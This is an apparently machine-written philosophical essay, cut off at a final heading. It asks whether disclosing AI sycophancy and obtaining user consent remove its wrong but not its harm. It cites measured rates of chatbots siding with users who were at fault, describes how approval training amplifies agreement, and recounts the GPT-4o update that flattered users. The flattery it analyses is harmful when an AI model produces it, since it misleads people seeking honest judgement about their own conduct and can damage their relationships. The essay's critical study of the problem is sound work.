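# Whether disclosure and user consent cure the wrong of AI flattery but not the harm

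## AI flattery, and the difference between a wrong and a harm

AI flattery, or sycophancy, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than the facts or good judgement support. A chatbot may abandon a correct answer because the user objects to it, or assure someone who behaved badly that anyone would have done the same. Developers have tried to train the tendency away, with partial success. Another response is to tell users that the chatbot flatters, explain the training behind it, or let them choose how agreeable it should be. This candour seems to be a good answer to the complaint that flattery is disrespectful, but a weaker one to the worry that it leads people into bad decisions, because a person can know that a chatbot praises too easily and still believe the praise. Together, these reactions lead to what may be called the split claim, that disclosure and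 consent remove the wrong of AI flattery but not its harm. Disclosure means telling users about a system's nature, tendencies, incentives or instructions, or about a particular reply. Consent means giving up a claim against a certain kind of treatment, in an informed and voluntary way.

Suppose a woman's brother lent her two thousand pounds, which she promised to repay by the spring. In the summer, with the debt still unpaid, she booked a holiday. He brought it up at a family dinner and she walked out. She tells a chatbot all of this and asks whether she was right. The chatbot answers that she was, that her brother should not have embarrassed her and that she deserves a rest, although her own account suggests otherwise.

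Chatbots do give answers like this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used only posts where the forum had voted the poster at fault, and the models cleared the poster in 51% of these cases on average. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reports lower figures. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. The two results are compatible because Anthropic counted every request for guidance, while Cheng and colleagues counted only those where the honest answer was unwelcome. In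 one common pattern in Anthropic's data, Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. The company then trained its next model on invented relationship scenarios, and that model's rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance was half its predecessor's. Anthropic does not say how much of the drop came from the new training data, because so much else changes between models.

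*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours count. Most included open flattery of the user as a person and deference to the user's opinions, even through selective framing. They were divided about a warm tone or softened criticism. Where researchers draw the line affects measurement. One benchmark, built on factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered, while another, built on personal advice, ranked it the least. The answer to the woman is a clear case, because it explicitly endorses her view of the quarrel.

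In ordinary English, a sycophant is an insincere person who wants something from someone powerful. Ye and colleagues use "sycophancy" for a pattern in a model's outputs, without assuming any intent. The model could also have told the woman she was right without anyone at the company wanting it to.

### How approval training produces flattery

Approval training trains a model on people's ratings of its replies, which rewards replies that people like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the wider process. Developers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. Then they give it prompts, score its replies, and adjust it to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Whether users like a reply is one of several things that determine its score.

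Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a taste for agreement passes through this machinery (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of approval training). People first compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. If raters lean towards replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement higher. The chatbot's training then shifts its behaviour towards high scores. In the idealised version the new probability of a reply is proportional to

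old probability × e^(β × score),

where β stands for how hard the developers push.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that raters prefer the agreeing reply to the correcting one 73 times in 100. Under the usual statistical model, that corresponds to a score gap of 1. Suppose also that the chatbot initially agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and that all agreeing replies earn one score and all corrections another. Training then raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 73% with β at 1, and to 95% with β at 3. At the higher setting, a moderate preference among raters produces agreement in nearly every case, even though no one asked for agreement at any step. The raters may have found the agreeing reply kinder, or shared the user's mistake. If the starting model almost never endorses the error, training has little to amplify.

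Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting replies more aggressively by score made the output more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Approval training therefore does not always push towards flattery, and on most of these questions it favoured the truth. However, these questions had known correct answers, so the result may not extend to matters that lack them, such as a family quarrel.

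The best-known case from a deployed product came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger "in ways that were not intended", according to OpenAI. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it came to believe that the changes together had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI chose to release it because the users who tried it liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

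Approval training may explain less of AI flattery than is usually assumed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training, and ran three sycophancy tests on each. By the end of the earlier stage, in which a model learns from example answers, every sycophancy score had already reached at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues note, however, that many of the example answers were written by larger commercial models that had already been through approval training, so the smaller models may have picked up the tendency to agree from them. Approval training is still a source of flattery, but its share is unsettled, and a company that blamed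 all of the flattery on its users' clicks would be claiming too much.

### Wrongs, harms and the effect of consent

A wrong is a breach of something owed to a person, and a harm is a setback to a person's interests. Either can occur without the other, though they often occur together. If a dealer forges a car's service record and the buyer pays a good price for a wreck, the deception wrongs her and the loss of her money harms her. Much of daily life involves neither, as when a librarian recommends a novel and the reader enjoys it.

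Wrongs and harms can also occur separately. If a baker opens a shop across the street from an older one and sells better bread at a fair price, the older shop may close. Its owner would suffer a serious harm, but nobody would have wronged him, because he had no claim on his customers' loyalty. An example in Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* illustrates the reverse case. Someone exaggerates the health risks of smoking to a woman called Sally so that she will not smoke. If the lie works, her lungs benefit, but she still has a complaint, because someone misstated the facts on a question that was hers to decide.

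Losing control over her own decision might itself be a setback for Sally, in which case the lie harmed her after all. A harm is harder to find in a case from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, which Healey (2017) discusses in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*. A stranger lets himself into your house with keys that do not damage the lock, naps in your bed wearing clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves no trace. He clearly should not have been there, but it is difficult to say what you have lost.

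The word "harm" hides this distinction because it has more than one sense. *Harm to Self* (Feinberg, 1986) separates a neutral sense, a setback to someone's interests, from a normative sense, a violation of someone's rights. For the purposes of criminal law, Feinberg reserves "harm" for setbacks that are also wrongs. That suits his subject, but it would settle the present question by definition. If only wrongful setbacks are harms, removing the wrong also removes the harm, so the claim that disclosure and consent cure the wrong but not the harm would be false regardless of how flattery affects users. That claim needs the neutral sense, so from here on "harm" means a setback to someone's interests, whether or not it is wrongful.

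A harm in the neutral sense does not require a culprit. Feinberg remarks in another essay that an earthquake or a plague can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense. A chatbot without intentions can therefore harm the woman, whether or not anyone has wronged her. But a false belief does not automatically set back a person's interests. Feinberg denies that becoming a worse person makes someone worse off, unless that person had an interest in having a good character, and similar reasoning applies to false beliefs. The chatbot's answer harms the woman to the extent that she has a stake in what it affects. She certainly has a stake in her relationship with her brother, and perhaps also in seeing her own conduct clearly, since she asked about it.

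The chapter *Consent to Harm* (2009) translates the old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* as "to one who consents no wrong is done". *Injuria* looks like "injury" to English readers, but it means a wrong. According to Gerald Dworkin's *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011), the principle holds that a person cannot be wrongfully harmed by conduct to which he has fully consented. This rules out only wrongful harm, so he can still be harmed.

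Feinberg's account of consent explains why. Consent cancels a duty that the other person would otherwise owe, but it does not lessen any injury or loss that results. Two enemies agree to settle a grudge with their fists, and one breaks the other's nose. The loser did not want a broken nose and did his best to avoid it, but he has no grievance because he accepted the risk. His injury is still as bad as it would have been in an ambush. Similarly, a gambler who loses a large bet has no grievance, but he has still lost the money.

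Consent has limits even as a cure for the wrong. Feinberg insists that it removes the consenter's grievance without clearing the other party of all responsibility for what follows. Someone who profits from another person's foolish agreement may deserve blame from third parties, though he has not wronged the person who agreed. A company that sells flattery to people who knowingly asked for it might be open to the same criticism. The maxim itself is also contested. *Consent to Harm* raises the question whether violations of dignity are harms to which a person cannot consent, which would matter a good deal if flattery violated dignity. Consent also binds only the person who gives it. The woman's brother has not agreed to anything, yet he may never get an apology or his two thousand pounds.

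### The split claim, step by step

With these distinctions in place, the argument for the split claim runs as follows.

1. Flattery wrongs a user by going round her judgement: it moves her to a belief or a choice without giving her good reasons for it.
2. A chatbot does not go round the judgement of a user who knows about the flattery and agrees to it.
3. So disclosure and consent remove the wrong.
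4. Knowing and agreeing do not undo the effect of flattery on what the user believes and chooses.
5. So the harm remains.

The first premise draws on the familiar idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses this idea along with several rivals. The step to the third premise assumes that bypassing someone's reasoning is the only wrong in flattery. If there is a second wrong, disclosure might cure the first but not the second. The fourth premise is a psychological claim that only experiments can support.

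The second premise also confuses knowing with agreeing. A passenger who notices that the taxi is taking the long way round knows what is happening but hasn't agreed to it. If flattery is wrong because it is hidden, knowing about it might be enough to end the wrong, but the volenti maxim requires agreement.

A deeper difficulty is that the second and fourth premises seem to conflict. Suppose the woman knows that the chatbot flatters, has agreed to it, and still comes away surer that her brother is at fault, only because the chatbot took her side. The fourth premise predicts this outcome, but it also looks very much like flattery bypassing her judgement, which the second premise rules out. Stronger evidence of lasting harm may therefore make it more doubtful that disclosure and consent cure the wrong. A defender of the split claim can reply that wine clouds the judgement of someone who knowingly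 chose to drink it, yet the merchant who sold it has not bypassed that person's judgement. Whether flattery is enough like wine for this reply to work depends on what the wrong of flattery is.

The three kinds of remedy at issue differ in how much knowledge they give users and how much agreement they require. A warning tells users that the chatbot flatters. It can be a warning label, which is a general notice that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong, or a reply flag, which is attached to one particular reply. Incentive disclosure tells users what the model was rewarded for in training and what its maker gains from their approval. An agreeableness setting lets users choose how warm, supportive or critical the chatbot is. OpenAI leaned towards settings after the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised features that would give users more control over how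 ChatGPT behaves, alongside changes to training. The woman could read a warning label or an incentive disclosure and do nothing, but a setting requires her to choose, so it comes closest to asking for her consent.

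## What makes flattery a wrong, and whether telling the user removes it

Suppose that before describing the quarrel, the woman reads a notice that the chatbot tends to take the user's side, even when the user is at fault, partly because it was trained on people's ratings. She understands and believes the notice. The chatbot then gives the same answer as before, and she comes away surer that her brother was to blame. Does the answer still wrong her?

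Korsgaard writes in *What's Wrong With Lying?* that consequentialists think lying is wrong because it has harmful consequences, whereas Kantians think it violates the autonomy of the person who hears the lie. If flattery were wrong only because of its harmful consequences, disclosure could not remove the wrong and leave the harm. But few philosophers take this view of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation sometimes benefits its target, and most people object to it even then. Manipulation may therefore be wrong for some other reason, even if harm makes it worse.

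Most of the other proposals define manipulation, so they show that flattery is a wrong only if manipulating people ordinarily wrongs them. The philosopher Sophie Gibert denies this and thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. In one of her examples, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters will seem cheap. Gibert thinks this manipulates the customer without wronging him. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that many of Gibert's examples are morally controversial. Where such tactics are acceptable, the conventions of a competitive activity can explain why, so manipulation may still be wrong by default. This dispute matters less for the woman who asked for advice about her brother than for the customer. She did not enter a contest, so no convention of bargaining or play excuses the answer she got. Gibert could also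 find that the answer infringed a right, because her reply to another example relies on a right not to be misled.

### Hidden influence

The covert-influence account is the best support for the split claim. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions that exploits a weakness in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Such influence undermines autonomy because it can lead people to pursue ends they have not chosen, or to act for reasons that are not their own. Susser and colleagues call this a harm, but they mean a harm to the process of deciding, not a bad outcome, so someone who secretly steers a friend into eating better also inflicts it. In this report's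 terms, it is a candidate for the wrong.

Without the notice, the woman's case fits most of this definition, leaving aside for now whether anyone intended the influence. She takes the answer as a judgement on her story, unaware that a preference for agreement helped shape it. The weakness is the ordinary wish to be in the right. With the notice, the influence is no longer covert. Susser and colleagues reason that people can take account of an influence they know about when making a decision. The woman may do so badly, but then the mistake is her own. On this account, disclosure removes the wrong even if her belief is as distorted as before. The flatterer is then like the wine merchant, who clouds his customer's judgement but does not bypass it.

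Whether telling the woman removes the wrong depends on how much she understands. Susser and colleagues warn that just telling people they are targets does not neutralise the manipulation. People would also need to know who is influencing them, how and why, and ordinary notices tend to leave out what matters or bury it in detail. A notice the woman clicked past would change nothing. Even one she understood might leave something hidden, if she could not tell whether this particular answer was flattery.

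Critics object that much manipulation happens in the open. People usually notice when someone nags them or tries to make them feel guilty. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She cancels out of guilt, although his tactic is plain to see. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, has an example closer to flattery. Dan, who feels lazy, tells John that a maths problem is too difficult for him but that John will solve it in no time. John knows he has a weakness for this sort of praise, but it still works on him.

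Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly use guilt or temptation to influence others have usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed, so strictly speaking they only attempted manipulation. Klenk finds this implausible because whether one person manipulates another would then depend on how observant the other person is. If the victim discovered the attempt by luck, it would no longer count as manipulation, and a victim who could have noticed it but didn't would seem partly at fault. Governments might also decide to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. This last worry applies to chatbots, since on this view a company could end the wrong by publishing a notice, without changing its model. The worry about luck applies less well, because a company that publishes an honest notice changes its own conduct, while a victim's lucky discovery doesn't change what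 the manipulator did.

Another defence is that the manipulator's intention stays hidden. Radim Bělohrad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Yet a teenager who nags for a new phone makes no secret of wanting one. Bělohrad answers that the test is whether manipulators could state their intentions outright. Cohen replies that sometimes they could, and points to placebo pills that work even when the doctor explains that they are placebos. If Bělohrad were right, disclosure would have to cover what the company gains from the woman's approval, as well as what the chatbot tends to do.

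The counterexamples suggest that manipulation need not be hidden, but they show less clearly that open manipulation wrongs people. A patient who knowingly takes a placebo has no complaint against the doctor, even if Cohen is right to call the treatment manipulation. Janice may have a complaint, but her father pressured her, and the chatbot did not pressure the woman. John is the best comparison, and Dan does not obviously wrong him, since John saw what Dan was doing and could have handed the problem back. A defender of the split claim could therefore concede that open flattery is manipulation and still hold that only hidden flattery wrongs anyone. The defender would then have to explain why hiding flattery makes it wrong, and an appeal to autonomy may not be enough. Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that a person can be fully autonomous while someone manipulates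 them, and that only empirical tests could show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

### Mistaken beliefs and bad reasons

On the faulty-state account, the wrong depends on the state the influence leaves a person in. Robert Noggle's 1996 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Barnhill's version adds that falling short is typically, or probably in the circumstances, not in the person's own interest.

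The chatbot's answer leaves the woman worse in all these respects. She falsely believes she was in the right. She thinks more about her embarrassment at dinner than the unpaid two thousand pounds, and she feels aggrieved when she ought to feel a little ashamed. In the case as described, the notice corrects none of this, so the wrong remains. On this account, disclosure removes the wrong only by preventing the mistake, which also prevents any harm the mistake would have caused.

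It is less clear whether an announced influence still counts as trickery. Suppose a greengrocer puts up a sign admitting that his scales read heavy, but keeps charging by them. A customer reads the sign, forgets to correct for the error and overpays. The greengrocer has not exactly tricked her, though she may well ask why he did not repair the scales. On Noggle's 1996 definition, whether he tricked her depends on what he was trying to do. He was trying to give customers a false belief about the weight if he knew that most of them would forget the sign and was counting on it, but not if he meant the sign to protect them. A company could publish a notice about flattery with either intention.

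In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader account, on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake of any kind, including acting against one's own better judgement. The change is meant to cover nagging and other pressure, which can work on people who know what is happening, so being open about an influence does not stop it from being manipulative. If the woman knows that the chatbot's reassurance is worth little and lets it settle the matter anyway, she acts against her better judgement. But Noggle also holds that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, and critics doubt that this captures why people experience manipulation as a violation. People often make mistakes that set back their interests without anyone wronging them. If flattery is bad only in the way that a mistake is bad, it is hard to say how its wrong differs from its harm.

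Massimo Renzo has a more specific account, also set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. They use people's own reasoning to make them fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. The woman was trying to respond to her reasons when she asked whether she had been right, and the answer steered her away from the apology and the repayment.

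Renzo's account is a problem for the first premise of the split claim, that flattery wrongs a user by bypassing her judgement. If flattery works through her judgement, it may still wrong a warned user who is exercising that judgement. A notice would reduce the interference if it helped the woman respond to her reasons, but not if it left her just as misled. The clause about wrong reasons also allows for a wrong without harm. Suppose the chatbot later praises her generosity, and she repays her brother only to live up to the praise. Both of them are better off, but the developer may still have wronged her if it intended the influence.

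The faulty-state account has more difficulty explaining cases where people end up believing the truth. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) imagines that James will inherit money from his cousin Jacques, who is convinced that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. James finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, intending for him to kill himself. Gorin thinks this is manipulation, although James offers only serious arguments and does nothing to impair his cousin's thinking. A milder case involving flattery is a chatbot that tells a gifted writer her story is excellent, as it tells nearly everyone. Her belief is true and her pleasure is fitting, but the praise had little to do with the story.

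### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own definition of manipulation, the indifference account, can explain what is wrong in the writer's case. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals to that person any reasons there are to do so. The manipulator need not want the person to be mistaken. A parent may care a great deal about a toddler's reasons to eat vegetables and still choose a bribe because it works, not because it teaches the child anything. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) compares manipulation with bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech without concern for whether it is true, whereas a liar means to say something false.

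Approval training fits this description reasonably well when the answer that pleases the user differs from a fair judgment of the case, as in the quarrel. The merits of the user's case then count only to the extent that the raters care about them.

A notice does not change how the developer selects replies, so the chatbot is as indifferent to the woman's reasons as before. It would be just as indifferent if she recognised the answer as flattery, ignored it and rang her brother to apologise. On the indifference account, disclosure can therefore prevent the harm and leave the wrong in place, which is nearly the reverse of the split claim.

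A developer might answer that an honest notice is itself a sign of care, but that depends partly on what the notice contains. Klenk's definition concerns reasons for the specific belief that the influence produces, which here is the woman's belief that her brother was at fault. A general warning gives her a reason to distrust the answer, but it does not direct her to the debt, the holiday or the broken promise. A notice that pointed out what the answer had ignored would do so, but a system that could produce that notice could presumably have given a better answer.

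The developer's purpose also matters. A company that checked whether users understood its warning, and rewrote it if they didn't, would show some concern for their understanding. A company that posted the same warning for legal protection, knowing that hardly anyone would take it in, would be careless about the warning as well as the answer. The case of James and Jacques illustrates that people can offer sound reasons manipulatively, so a warning can be true without showing care.

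Klenk suspects that careless influence is often permissible, as with young children, so something else must explain why carelessness would wrong the woman. The most likely explanation is that she asked for an assessment, and whoever offers to assess a person's conduct owes her some attention to its merits. The praise on a "World's Best Sister" mug is also given without regard to merits, but people don't ask a mug to assess their conduct. If disclosure led people to treat a chatbot's agreement like the praise on the mug, agreement given without regard to merits might no longer wrong them. One notice is unlikely to achieve that while the chatbot keeps answering requests for advice.

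### The chance to refuse

The assent account comes from Kant and does not need a definition of manipulation. It holds that people wrong others by treating them in a way they have no chance to agree to or refuse. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, stresses that the test is whether the other person can assent, not whether they would object. Someone can assent only if they know what is going on and have some power over it. An action fails the test if its nature and effect depend on the other person's ignorance or powerlessness. Lies fail because they deceive only people who do not know that they are lies. Korsgaard adds that a liar treats another person's reason as a tool, by working out what will make it produce the result he wants.

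One of Korsgaard's examples is a borrower who falsely promises to repay money next week. The lender cannot agree to this, because he does not know what the borrower is really offering. If he knows the promise is false and hands over the money anyway, Korsgaard argues that he still has not accepted a false promise, because his knowledge changes what is happening between them. If he says openly that he knows, he has made a gift, and if he keeps quiet, he has only pretended to accept the promise.

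Disclosure can similarly change what happens to the woman. Without the notice, she asks for a judgement and receives something pleasing instead, and she cannot agree to that because she does not know about it. With the notice, she can choose to accept the answer as comfort or ask a friend instead.

In the case as described, however, she also came away surer about her brother. To become surer, she had to treat the answer as evidence, although the notice had told her that the chatbot would probably take her side regardless. She could have been comforted while keeping that in mind, but her belief seems to have changed only because she lost sight of it. If so, the flattery still fails Korsgaard's test in the respect that matters most. A fuller notice might help by explaining that people who know about flattery can still fall for it, because she could then decide whether to take that risk. She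 would also need to be able to refuse. However well she understood the risk, she could not do so if every chatbot available to her flattered in the same way, or if her employer required her to use this one.

Even a real chance to refuse may not be enough for respect. A doctor might put up a sign in his waiting room saying that he tells patients whatever will keep them cheerful. His patients could go elsewhere, but he would still have a duty to tell them what is wrong with them. Patricia Greenspan, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. Those terms may require more than giving people a chance to leave.

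Onora O'Neill also asks, in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985), whether the other person could possibly have consented. Samuel Kahn, discussing her argument, notes that examples of deceit and coercion depend on an analysis of why these rule out consent, and that nobody supplies it. The missing analysis matters for disclosed flattery, which is not plain deceit, so comparing it with lying cannot settle the case.

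### Counterfeit praise

Philosophers have written little about flattery itself. In *Flattery*, Eylon and Heyd (2008) describe it as excessive praise meant to win the hearer's favour, and they compare it with bribery. Unlike gold coins, which keep their value when used as a bribe, a compliment loses its value when someone uses it to flatter. This happens even if the compliment is true and the flatterer knows it, because he might just as well have given a false one if that had been useful.

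The gifted writer's story is excellent, but she has learned nothing about it from a chatbot that calls nearly every story excellent. Disclosure tells her that the chatbot's praise is flattery, so nobody is deceiving her now, but it does not give her the honest opinion she wanted. It also casts doubt on the chatbot's accurate compliments. Whether the flattery still wrongs her depends on whether anyone owed her an honest opinion. The doctor in the earlier example owes one to his patients, but it is harder to say what a chatbot's developer owes to someone who has read the disclosure.

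Eylon and Heyd hold that flattery normally succeeds only with people who believe the compliment is honest. They explain the exceptions by saying that people who see through flattery may still enjoy being important enough to flatter, or may detect some real admiration in it. A chatbot's flattery gives little basis for either pleasure, because the chatbot flatters almost everyone and presumably admires no one. If the woman knows this and the answer still moves her, something other than these pleasures must explain it.

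Drawing on Plato, Eylon and Heyd also argue that flattery corrupts the person who receives it. It exploits vanity and a lack of self-respect, and replaces honest esteem with something hard to tell apart from it. They think people who accept praise they know to be insincere share responsibility for the flattery. Disclosure may therefore increase the user's share of the blame, but it does not clear the flatterer, just as an official's knowing what a bribe is for does not clear the briber. Being wary of flattery does not always protect people either. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, the conspirator Decius boasts that he can flatter Caesar by telling him that he hates flatterers. A notice that congratulated users on being too shrewd for flattery would flatter them in much the same way. People who learn to suspect all praise can no longer accept an honest compliment, which Eylon and Heyd also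 regard as a defect.

### Whether a chatbot can wrong anyone

A natural objection is that a chatbot has no intentions and so cannot wrong anybody, even if it can harm them. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, and so does Renzo. On a strict reading, if nobody intended the influence, the woman's case was never manipulation, with or without a notice.

The people who released the chatbot do have intentions, however, and they can wrong its users without having wanted it to flatter them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Marcia Baron's argument that a person can manipulate by intending to get someone to do something while being reckless about the means. The same entry discusses software that tries various designs and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as continued use of a platform. One could call such software manipulative because its designer did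 not take enough care to prevent manipulation. A company that trains a model on users' approval, learns that the model flatters them and releases it anyway is in a similar position.

Publishing a notice that a model flatters people makes the influence less hidden. But it also shows that the developer knows about the flattery, so the developer can no longer claim ignorance as a partial excuse.

Klenk's 2022 chapter goes further and argues that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions, because manipulation depends on how the influence affected them. In Klenk's view, behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello's false belief about his wife would have been just as much a product of manipulation if Iago had been a robot, but not if it had come from a bad dream, even though the result would still have been tragic.

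On this view, the woman can be wronged through a machine. But the view cannot show that flattery is a wrong, because it assumes an injustice without saying what it is. It therefore leaves the disagreement about disclosure unresolved. The notice ends the injustice if it lay in hiding the chatbot's tendency to agree, but not if it lay in offering a judgement on her conduct without regard for the merits.

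### What the accounts imply for the split claim

The table compares two users who have read and understood the notice, one who still believes the flattery and one who sees through it. Both cases assume the developer knows enough about the flattery to be answerable for it.

| Account | What makes flattery a wrong | Told, but still believes it | Told, and sees through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence | The influence is hidden and exploits a weakness | No wrong | No wrong |
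| Faulty state | It leads to a mistaken belief, an unfitting emotion or a poor choice | Wrong remains | At most an attempted wrong |
| Renzo | It intentionally interferes with responding to reasons | Wrong remains, if the developer intends the interference | At most an attempted wrong |
| Indifference | The method disregards whether it shows the user good reasons | Wrong remains, unless the disclosure shows real care | Wrong remains, with the same exception |
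| Assent | The user has no chance to agree or refuse | Doubtful, because the effect may still depend on her ignorance | No wrong of this kind, if she is able to refuse |
| Eylon and Heyd | The praise is counterfeit and corrupts the person who accepts it | The praise is still counterfeit, and the user shares the blame | The praise is still counterfeit, but it is less likely to corrupt |

The split claim is true only if disclosure removes the wrong while the effect on the user's beliefs persists. On the covert-influence account, the premises about the wrong and the harm are independent, because whether anyone wronged the woman depends on what she knew about the influence, not on what she believed after the conversation. On the faulty-state account, the mistaken belief that sets back her interests also makes the flattery a wrong, so evidence that the harm survives disclosure is evidence that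 the wrong survives too. Renzo's account has much the same implication whenever the developer intends the interference.

The premises are also independent on the indifference account, but this does not help the split claim, because on that account the wrong normally remains after disclosure, whatever the user ends up believing. On the assent account, the premises are independent only if the lasting effect does not depend on something the user failed to understand.

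An experiment that found warned users were as misled as unwarned ones would therefore not settle by itself whether disclosure removes the wrong. Someone who accepts the covert-influence account could take the result as support for the split claim that disclosure and consent cure the wrong but not the harm, while someone who accepts the faulty-state account would conclude that disclosure had failed to remove the wrong.

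## What there is to disclose: tendencies, training incentives and single replies

The woman read in the notice that the chatbot tends to take the user's side, partly because it was trained on people's ratings. A company could also tell her that she is talking to an AI, what instructions the chatbot is following, or that the reply on her screen flatters her. Some of these five pieces of information help her judge the answer about her brother much more than others.

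A user probably benefits least from knowing that she is talking to an AI. She learns that no friend is siding with her out of loyalty. But she could also conclude that a machine has no reason to please her and must be impartial, which would make the flattery more convincing.

Knowing that a chatbot tends to flatter gives a user a reason to trust its agreement less, and perhaps to ask a friend instead. If she also knows about the training incentive, she can better predict when flattery is likely. If the company rewarded replies that people liked, the risk is greatest where the truth is unwelcome, so she should be warier of the chatbot's replies about a family quarrel than about train times.

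Chatbots also follow a system prompt, written instructions that the company places before each conversation and that users usually do not see. During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed these instructions on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, before it began restoring the older model. Someone who described the same quarrel on Sunday afternoon and again on Monday morning might have received two different verdicts without knowing why. If the woman could read an instruction to be warm and encouraging, she could discount some of the warmth. An instruction not to flatter might reassure her too much, because a model trained to flatter can keep doing so despite the instruction.

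A flag on a single reply would be the most useful disclosure, since it concerns the answer the user is about to rely on. If flags were reliable, she could set a flagged answer aside and go on trusting the others.

### From a general warning to a particular reply

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, distinguishes openness about a type of influence from openness about each instance of it. A nudge steers people's choices through the way the options are presented, as when a school cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level. A government could announce that it will use nudges, or that it will splice subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme. Both announcements disclose the type of influence, but a diner can see where the salad is, while a viewer cannot notice the picture without special equipment. Bovens thinks it may be enough that a watchful person could in principle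 spot each instance. A billboard beside the food explaining the arrangement would go further, but it would also weaken the nudge, because these techniques work best when people are unaware of them.

A warning label discloses a general tendency to flatter but doesn't identify which replies are flattering. Suppose one verdict in four is flattery, roughly the rate Anthropic found in conversations about relationships. A user who knows this figure still cannot tell whether the verdict she received is one of the flattering ones. If she trusts every verdict a little less, she will underrate the three honest ones and still overrate the flattering one. In the same way, always subtracting ten minutes won't correct a watch that runs fast only on some days.

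The wording of the reply may not help her either. "You were right to leave" could be flattery or a fair judgement, depending on whether she was right. To tell which, she would have to assess the quarrel herself, which is what she wanted the chatbot to do.

She is still better off than the television viewer. She could open a new conversation and tell the story as if she were her brother. If the chatbot now sides with him, she learns that this particular reply depended on who was asking. Flattery may therefore pass Bovens's test for a user with enough time and suspicion, though someone who has just walked out of a family dinner may not want to argue her brother's case.

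A warning can also leave out relevant facts about the type. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, distinguish facts about a person's surroundings, facts about how those surroundings affect choices, and facts about who arranged them and why. In the cafeteria example, the salad is at eye level, its position makes people more likely to take it, and the staff put it there for that reason. A warning label covers only the first kind of fact, omitting that agreement can make people surer of themselves and that the company benefits when users are pleased.

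De Marco and Douglas also argue that people can resist an influence without being able to notice it. In their example, a company puts unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob, an employee who has avoided such food for years, suspects nothing but easily resists the snacks and looks for something healthier. Similarly, a woman who always rang her brother after a quarrel might escape the effects of flattery she didn't know about. Disclosure is therefore not the only protection, but Jacob's case leaves open whether awareness would be enough to protect someone without his habits.

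### Detecting flattery in a single reply

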